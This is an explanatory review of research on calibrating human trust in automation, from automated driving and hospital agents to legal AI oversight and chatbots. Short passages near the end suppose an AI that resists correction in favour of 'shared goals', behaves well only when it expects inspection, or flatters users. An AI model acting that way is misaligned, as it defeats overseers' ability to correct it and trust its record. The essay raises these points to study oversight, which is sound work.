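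In another experiment from the same project, twelve people tried to spot changes in the vehicles around them while the simulator screen sometimes went blank for a second, to imitate a glance away from the road. The blanks hurt their performance more than a demanding spoken task did, but the spoken task lowered their confidence more. People may therefore underestimate how much a brief glance away impairs them. This result bears more directly on Lee's theory of trust, because such errors in self-confidence could distort people's choice between manual and automatic control.

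### When better automation weakens the backup

Reliable automation lets drivers pay less attention to driving, but they need that attention when the automation fails. In an experiment before the display study, Seppelt and colleagues found that drivers who relied on cruise control in heavy traffic became slower to respond when the car ahead braked. The editorial *Driving Automation and Autonomy* attributes slow responses to the time a driver's pool of attention takes to grow to the level manual control requires. If so, telling drivers to keep their eyes on the road will not be enough. HFES (2018), the professional society for human factors, warned in a policy statement that disengagement, overreliance and the loss of manual skills could cancel out the benefits of automated driving.

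Lee made a similar point in The Washington Post's *Caution on autopilot* after two subway trains collided in Washington on 22 June 2009, killing nine people. He argued that better automation makes catastrophic failures harder to guard against because "you rely on it more and more". The same reasoning applies to cars. Communications of the ACM's *Making Automation Work* quoted his warning when discussing the crash. Investigators later traced the collision to failed track circuit modules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *2009 DC Metro Fatal Crash*.

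The warning can be true even if better automation reduces crashes overall. Suppose a system makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 hours and its driver catches 90% of them, leaving one expected crash. An improved version makes only one error in the same time, but its driver pays less attention and would catch only 40% of errors. The expected number of crashes falls to 0.6, although each error is now six times as likely to cause a crash. If the improved version made two errors, the expected number would be 1.2, and driving would be more dangerous than before.

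This matters for systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still need a driver to watch them. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty percent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The brake manufacturer Brembo paid for the survey, which recorded opinions rather than crashes. The finding on advertising still fits Lee and See's point that reputation shapes trust.

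Rose (2026), in *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety*, reports that older people are using Tesla's technology to keep driving for longer, while safety experts warn that the company may be overselling it. An older driver whose reactions have slowed may be right to think that the car usually drives better than she does, and comparing her trust in it with her self-confidence would favour the automation. But her slower reactions also make her less able to take over when the car makes a mistake, and the safety of a supervised system depends on both the car and the driver.

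Neither report directly tests Lee's warning, which would require measuring how often drivers catch a system's errors and how that changes as the system improves. The recent evidence does show that specialists consider misuse a serious problem now, and that people who may find it especially hard to take over the driving have a strong reason to use these systems.

Seppelt and Victor suggest that carmakers could avoid the most ambiguous arrangement, in which drivers may stop watching the road but must take over when alerted. Cars would offer either shared driving, in which the driver understands that she is responsible, or delegated driving, in which nobody expects her to step in. This would clarify the driver's role, but it would not prevent the misuse of supervised systems, whose drivers are already responsible.

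Driverless taxis are an example of delegated driving. Their passengers do not supervise them, so evidence about inattentive Tesla drivers does not show how safe these services are. Lee's warning could still apply to any remote staff who have to notice and correct a vehicle's mistakes.

### What people write about self-driving cars

Even when passengers have nothing to supervise in a self-driving vehicle, they have to decide whether to ride in it. In *Trust, Control, and Communication in the Transport Network*, Lee (2019) describes how he and Kolodge studied attitudes towards these vehicles using a J.D. Power survey of 7,947 US drivers in 2016 and 8,517 in 2017. Respondents rated how much they would trust a self-driving vehicle to operate without human input, and they could add comments. The responses were less favourable in 2017.

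Lee and Kolodge analysed the comments with *topic modelling*, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic is a set of probabilities for words, and each comment is a mixture of topics. A comment about hackers causing a crash might draw mostly on a topic about hacking and partly on one about accidents. The researchers then read typical comments and named each topic. They used *structural topic modelling*, a version of the method that also estimates how each topic's share varies with the year and the respondent's rating.

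They identified 13 topics in the comments. Comments about long testing tended to come with high ratings, while those about hacking and glitches tended to come with low ones. Self-driving accidents and the idea of trusting the technology once it matures both came up more often in 2017. Some people wrote about keeping control until the technology had proved itself, or about a discomfort they could not explain. One wrote, "I just don't feel comfortable with a car operating on its own", and added that they liked to be in charge.

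Two people can give the same low rating for different reasons. Someone waiting for evidence might change their mind after a few years of safe operation, but a better safety record may have little effect on someone who dislikes giving up control. A rating also doesn't show what people expect in the future. Under the topic of trusting mature technology, one person did not trust it "at this point of development", while another expected it to be safe by the time it went on sale.

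Lee connects the wish for control with *dread risk*, the fear of dangers that people can neither observe nor control. Citing the psychologist Paul Slovic's work, he says people perceive such risks as 1,000 times greater than risks they control. If that holds for self-driving cars, matching human drivers' safety record would not be enough to win people's trust. Lee advises letting people see what the automation is doing and giving them some way to direct it. This could make people more comfortable without making the vehicle any safer, so by Lee and See's standard, designers would also need to check that the extra trust was deserved.

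The survey is limited because few respondents in 2016 or 2017 could have ridden in a driverless car. Their comments show what people expected, and those expectations could change quickly with experience. Lee's talk also covers a study of how people act in fully automated vehicles. Passengers pressed the brake when there was no sign and the accelerator after slow intersections. Such actions can show a designer when a passenger is uneasy or impatient, which an overall trust rating can't.

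### Trust outside the car

The usual scale for automated driving has six levels, from a car that the driver controls entirely to one that needs no driver. In a 2018 article, *Perspectives on Automotive Automation and Autonomy*, Lee contrasted this view, which centres on one driver and one piece of automation, with a network view that includes remote operators, other road users, other automated vehicles and the several kinds of automation within a single car. A vehicle can become more autonomous, meaning that it needs less from its driver, and still depend on the rest of the network. Lee calls people who encounter the automation without choosing to use it "incidental users".

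In *Proxemics and Kinesics in Automated Vehicle–Pedestrian Communication* (2019), Domeyer, Dinparastdjadid, Lee and colleagues filmed pedestrian crossings in a mid-sized town in the American Midwest. They focused on the "short stop", in which a driver shows a pedestrian that the car will yield by stopping some way before the crosswalk. They measured it by timing how long the car took to reach the crosswalk once it began to accelerate again. They found evidence that drivers signal their intentions through how they move and position their cars.

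A driverless car that stops at the edge of a crosswalk might obey the law and still leave a pedestrian unsure whether to step out. The pedestrian is vulnerable and uncertain, as Lee and See's definition of trust requires, but has no controls or dashboard display and may have only the car's movement to go on. Domeyer and colleagues observed signals and did not measure trust, so their study only indirectly supports extending the theory to pedestrians.

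Later research suggests that people also expect pedestrians to adapt. In *Rules versus risk*, Bardutz and colleagues (2023) applied topic modelling to people's views of encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. People emphasised strict obedience to rules and the pedestrian's duty to be cautious and predictable more when the vehicle was self-driving, and talked more about reducing risk when the driver was human. *Rules versus risk* recommends that self-driving vehicles drive conservatively on city streets and communicate more clearly with people outside, so that the burden of adjusting does not fall on pedestrians.

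## From calibrating trust to overseeing AI

In Lee and See's theory, a person judges a machine whose capability is taken as given. This suits a pump controller, which works the same way whoever is in charge of it, but it suits a machine less well if it can adjust to the person, as a human driver does when a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2021, in print 2023) argued that the theory needed revising because automation was growing more capable and organisations were flattening their hierarchies, so people were supervising machines less often and working alongside them more often.

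Someone can judge a co-worker's abilities perfectly and still work badly with them. Chiou and Lee wrote that research on calibration had neglected cooperation and the whole system's ability to cope with surprises. Their new goal was to support a continuing process of "trusting", rather than to maximise or calibrate trust. They proposed doing this through *responsivity*, which is how well the automation adjusts to the person and the situation. This shifts some of the adjusting from the user to the machine.

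### Borrowing nurses from a software agent

Chiou and Lee had already studied cooperation in a hospital microworld, in *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience*. *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, Chiou's 2016 doctoral thesis under Lee, gives the details. Each participant ran one simulated hospital and a software agent ran its neighbour. Each hospital had six rooms, three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon for a minute, so a hospital could treat only three patients at once unless it borrowed nurses. When one hospital was busy, the other was quiet. The researchers told participants to treat as many patients as possible and let them decide whether to cooperate.

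The experiment came before the 2021 article, but it illustrates all four parts of the article's framework.

- The *decision situation* is how each side's choices affect the results for both. Lending a nurse in a quiet spell helps patients overall, but the lender may not get her back when the rush comes.
- *Semiotics* covers the signals that pass between the two sides and how each interprets them. Participants saw the agent's waiting room only as green, yellow or red, so they had to guess how badly it needed the nurse it was asking for.
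- The *interaction sequence* is the order in which things happen. Half the participants worked with a generous agent first and half with a less generous one. One group of 36 people started each trial with a quiet period, and another 36 started with a rush.
- *Strategy* is how each side chooses its actions over repeated encounters. The generous agent asked only for staff the participant had. It agreed to every request it could meet when it had one or two patients waiting, to 75% with three or four, and to 50% with five or six. The other agent asked without checking, and agreed to 50%, 25% and none.

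Participants who started with a quiet period accepted 35.8% of the generous agent's requests for staff they had, and 23% of the other agent's. Whether people started with a quiet period or a rush, the two hospitals together treated somewhat more patients when the agent was generous. People who started with a rush were slow to ask for help, and their requests peaked near the end of the rush, after a queue had built up.

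The two agents could schedule patients equally well but differed in how they asked and shared, so a measure of reliability would miss this difference. The experiment is weaker evidence about trust. Chiou takes lending staff as a demonstration of trust, but Lee and See had warned against inferring trust from behaviour. A participant who had borrowed fewer nurses from the less generous agent also had fewer to lend, and that agent's refusals could lower the joint score even if the participant behaved no differently.

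In a follow-up with 50 people, Chiou let each side give staff without waiting for a request. The two sides shared staff more freely, and their joint scores rose. Changing the rules of the exchange can therefore improve cooperation even if people are told nothing new about the machine.

Responsivity is much harder to measure than calibration. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica R. Lee (not John D. Lee) define it as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. They propose five criteria: whether the machine has the resources for its task, anticipates the person's needs, makes the division of work clear, understands its context, and puts shared goals first. They were still turning these into a rating scale. The last criterion is awkward for oversight because a machine that meets it favours shared goals over those of the person working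 with it when the two conflict. If the machine misjudged the shared goal, this could lead it to work against the person trying to correct it.

### Many agents at once

Lee had already questioned the picture of one operator and one machine in 2001. *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics* considered how someone might supervise hundreds of simple software agents or robots that organise themselves as ants do. The faster an ant colony settles on a trail, the less thoroughly it searches, and the balance depends on how strongly ants reinforce each other's trails and how much they wander at random. An operator might control a swarm by adjusting those two quantities instead of giving orders to each agent.

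An operator can't easily predict the swarm's behaviour from that of any one agent, so they have to divide attention between the individuals and the whole. They may miss a problem at one level while watching the other. Lee asked how people could calibrate their trust at both levels. In the terms of the 2004 theory, this is a further kind of specificity, because every agent may deserve trust on its own task while the group does not. The paper sets out a research problem and reports no experiment.

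The US National Academies took up related questions in *Human-AI Teaming*, a consensus study that the Air Force Research Laboratory supported. It listed 57 research objectives, and a Navy workshop later picked out five priorities, including better measures of how well teams of people and AI perform. The study's agenda is the collective position of a committee and does not necessarily reflect Lee's own views. The argument that designers should aim for responsivity instead of calibration comes from Chiou and Lee's article.

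### Lawyers and regulators

Others have applied the 2004 theory to overseeing modern AI. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, uses it to interpret New York lawyers' duties under a court policy on AI that took effect in June 2026. Under the policy's model rule, which judges may adopt, anyone who files a document written with AI must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the filing carefully and make sure it cites no invented cases. Guidance from the American Bar Association adds that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task.

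| Lawyer's duty | Williams's equivalent in the 2004 theory |
|---|---|
| Understand what the tool can and cannot do | Calibration |
| Check more or less according to tool and task | Functional specificity |
| Review the output before filing it | The decision whether to rely |

Williams sets trust aside because the law regulates what lawyers do rather than how they feel. He complains that lawyers can't fulfil these duties without knowing how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Nobody has collected that evidence for legal AI. Courts and bar associations have instead prescribed training, checklists and review. Even when the court system approves a tool, it certifies only that the tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

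The EU AI Act also draws on this line of research. Under its article on human oversight, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on them. This aim is narrower than Lee and See's because it covers over-reliance but not under-reliance, and an overseer who is aware of the tendency to over-rely still doesn't know which outputs to reject.

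### Telling people about a model's limits

An obvious remedy for overseers who lack evidence about a system is to give them some. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each person looked at 15 images of skin lesions, along with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, five groups received different introductions to the system. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

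The researchers compared people's ratings with how well the AI had performed. Only the introduction that disclosed the model's limits reliably affected calibration, and it did so for ratings of individual cases but not for trust in the system as a whole. Calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

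The set of images a person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. This may be partly due to how the study measured calibration. Someone who rates every system at 70% will look perfectly calibrated if the AI gets 70% of her cases right, but off by 20 points if it gets 50% right. Participants also had trouble separating their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. The study measured only what people reported, so it can't show whether a warning about limits would change what they did.

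### Measuring both kinds of error

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured what people did. In 24 trivia matches, 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two agents, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. Because the researchers recorded the first answer, they could see what the AI had changed.

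Across 1,440 of these decisions, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one of the two agents agreed with it, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. The agents' confidence scores helped little, because when people and AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence was close to guessing.

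In another part of the game, players could mute an agent to stop it answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, but 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment. The teams relied on agents for too long and then corrected themselves, as operators of the pasteurization plant had.

The participants were skilled, motivated, and able to find out quickly whether an answer was right, so error rates may be higher in ordinary work. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. The effect of an agent agreeing with a wrong answer is more likely than the percentages to carry over to newer models.

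### Why agreement and accuracy are not enough

Many studies record only how often people agree with an AI, or how often they end up with the right answer. Neither measure is enough to show appropriate reliance. Suppose three people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with access to an AI that gets 80 of them right. Ann accepts all of the AI's answers, while Ben accepts some and rejects others. Cat never looks at the AI, but she is also right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

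| | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Matches when the AI is right | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Differs when the AI is wrong | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers | 80 | 80 | 80 |

All three get the same result. Cat agrees with the AI 68 times without relying on it, and she appears to be the best at catching its mistakes. A researcher who knew only the final answers couldn't tell that she had ignored it. Ann's perfect agreement doesn't show that she trusts the AI either, since she may be short of time or under orders to use it.

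To measure appropriate reliance, a researcher needs the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the person's final answer and the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance and found 22 that met their criteria. Of the interventions they classified, seven improved appropriate reliance, five made it worse and six had no explicit effect. They also found that researchers still disagree about which measures to use, so a result that counts as an improvement in one study may not count as one in another. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so it is doubtful whether their findings apply to professional oversight.

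### Can anyone calibrate trust in a system that keeps changing?

A general-purpose AI model may be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar, and its developer may replace it within months. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a model's versatility can make it seem competent at everything and hide its weaknesses in particular fields.

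The 2004 theory addresses this, since specificity means adjusting trust to the task and the moment, but doing so can require a lot of checking. Suppose a lawyer wants to be 95% sure that a tool invents fewer than one citation in 100. She would have to check about 300 citations and find none invented, because a tool that invented exactly one in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of passing (0.99 to the power of 300). Strictly, she would have to repeat the test for each new kind of task and each new model. Few individual users could do that. Williams therefore wants computing researchers to supply shared error measures, regularly updated benchmarks, and software that lets institutions test tools on their own private data.

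### Outputs that nobody can check

Testing works only if someone can recognise a mistake. Williams points out that a lawyer can look up an invented case, but nothing in a draft reveals a controlling precedent that the AI left out. To find the omission, she would have to do the research she had given to the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues add that language models often give partly correct or subjective answers, and that people ask them about ethical and personal choices that have no agreed standard of correctness.

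Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance when people can't fully understand the automation, so they didn't assume that an operator could check everything. Overseers could redo a random sample of the work to estimate how often the AI leaves something out. This would help them calibrate their trust, but it would add little resolution, because they still couldn't tell which of the unchecked drafts had gaps. Explanations might help them tell, but Gor and colleagues found that the features that made people trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a correct answer. Sampling also fails for choices with no agreed standard, and Lee and See's 2004 theory is of little help with those.

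### Machines that seem to have aims

Lee and See assumed that a machine has no intentions of its own and does not trust its user back. These assumptions fit chatbots less well, because chatbots adapt to what a user says and, as Ibrahim and colleagues describe, tend to agree with users too readily. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) similarly argues that the theory of trust in automation captures only part of how people respond to chatbots, because it leaves out how users and chatbots influence each other.

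The theory can account for some of this without settling whether a machine really has intentions. The hospital agents followed a few fixed rules, yet people behaved differently towards the generous one. In *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, another thesis under Lee, Li (2023) also moved from performance to purpose. In a game about exploring with a space rover, participants first judged how well an AI teammate performed and then whether it would share power with the team. Li concluded that designers need to deal with an AI's errors and also with violations of trust in its purpose.

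An AI may have learned to pursue goals its designers did not intend, so their stated purpose is weaker evidence than it was for a pump controller. Performance may also be less informative. If a system behaved well only when it expected someone to check, the overseer could learn very little from a long record of good behaviour under inspection about how it behaved when it expected no check. Lee and See's three kinds of information would still be the right ones to look for, but the overseer would need to obtain them without relying on the system's cooperation.

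### Does trust get in the way?

Benk and Sokol (2026) go further in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, arguing that calibration is often the wrong question. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm coming. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter her, slips on the wet ground and hurts her head. Her trust matched the AI's accuracy, but a tool that helped her think might have asked whether she cared more about speed or shelter, or whether she should wait for the fog to clear.

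They separate three levels of decision: which option to choose, how to choose, and what the goals and options are. Trusting an AI is one way to choose, alongside following a rule, taking small steps or asking someone with more experience. Calibration works for what they call *small-world* problems, in which the possible states and outcomes are known. In a *large-world* problem, people may not know all their options or even what they want, and the AI may change their preferences as they talk to it, so there is no fixed standard against which to measure trust. They use *bidirectional alignment* to mean that people and AI should work out these uncertainties together.

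The title overstates the argument. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems but say researchers apply it too widely. They report no experiment and admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success because her reasoning was sound. Much of overseeing AI also consists of answering small-world questions, such as whether a cited case exists or a program passes its tests. Their criticism is strongest where an AI helps set the goals, because an overseer who only accepts or rejects its answers may never notice that it is solving the wrong problem.

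Chiou and Lee's concept of responsivity partly addresses this criticism, since it requires the machine to adapt to what people need as a situation develops. But a system that learns a user's preferences can also learn to flatter that user. People who work with responsive AI will still need calibrated trust, because they must judge accurately what the system is doing to tell useful adjustment from flattery.
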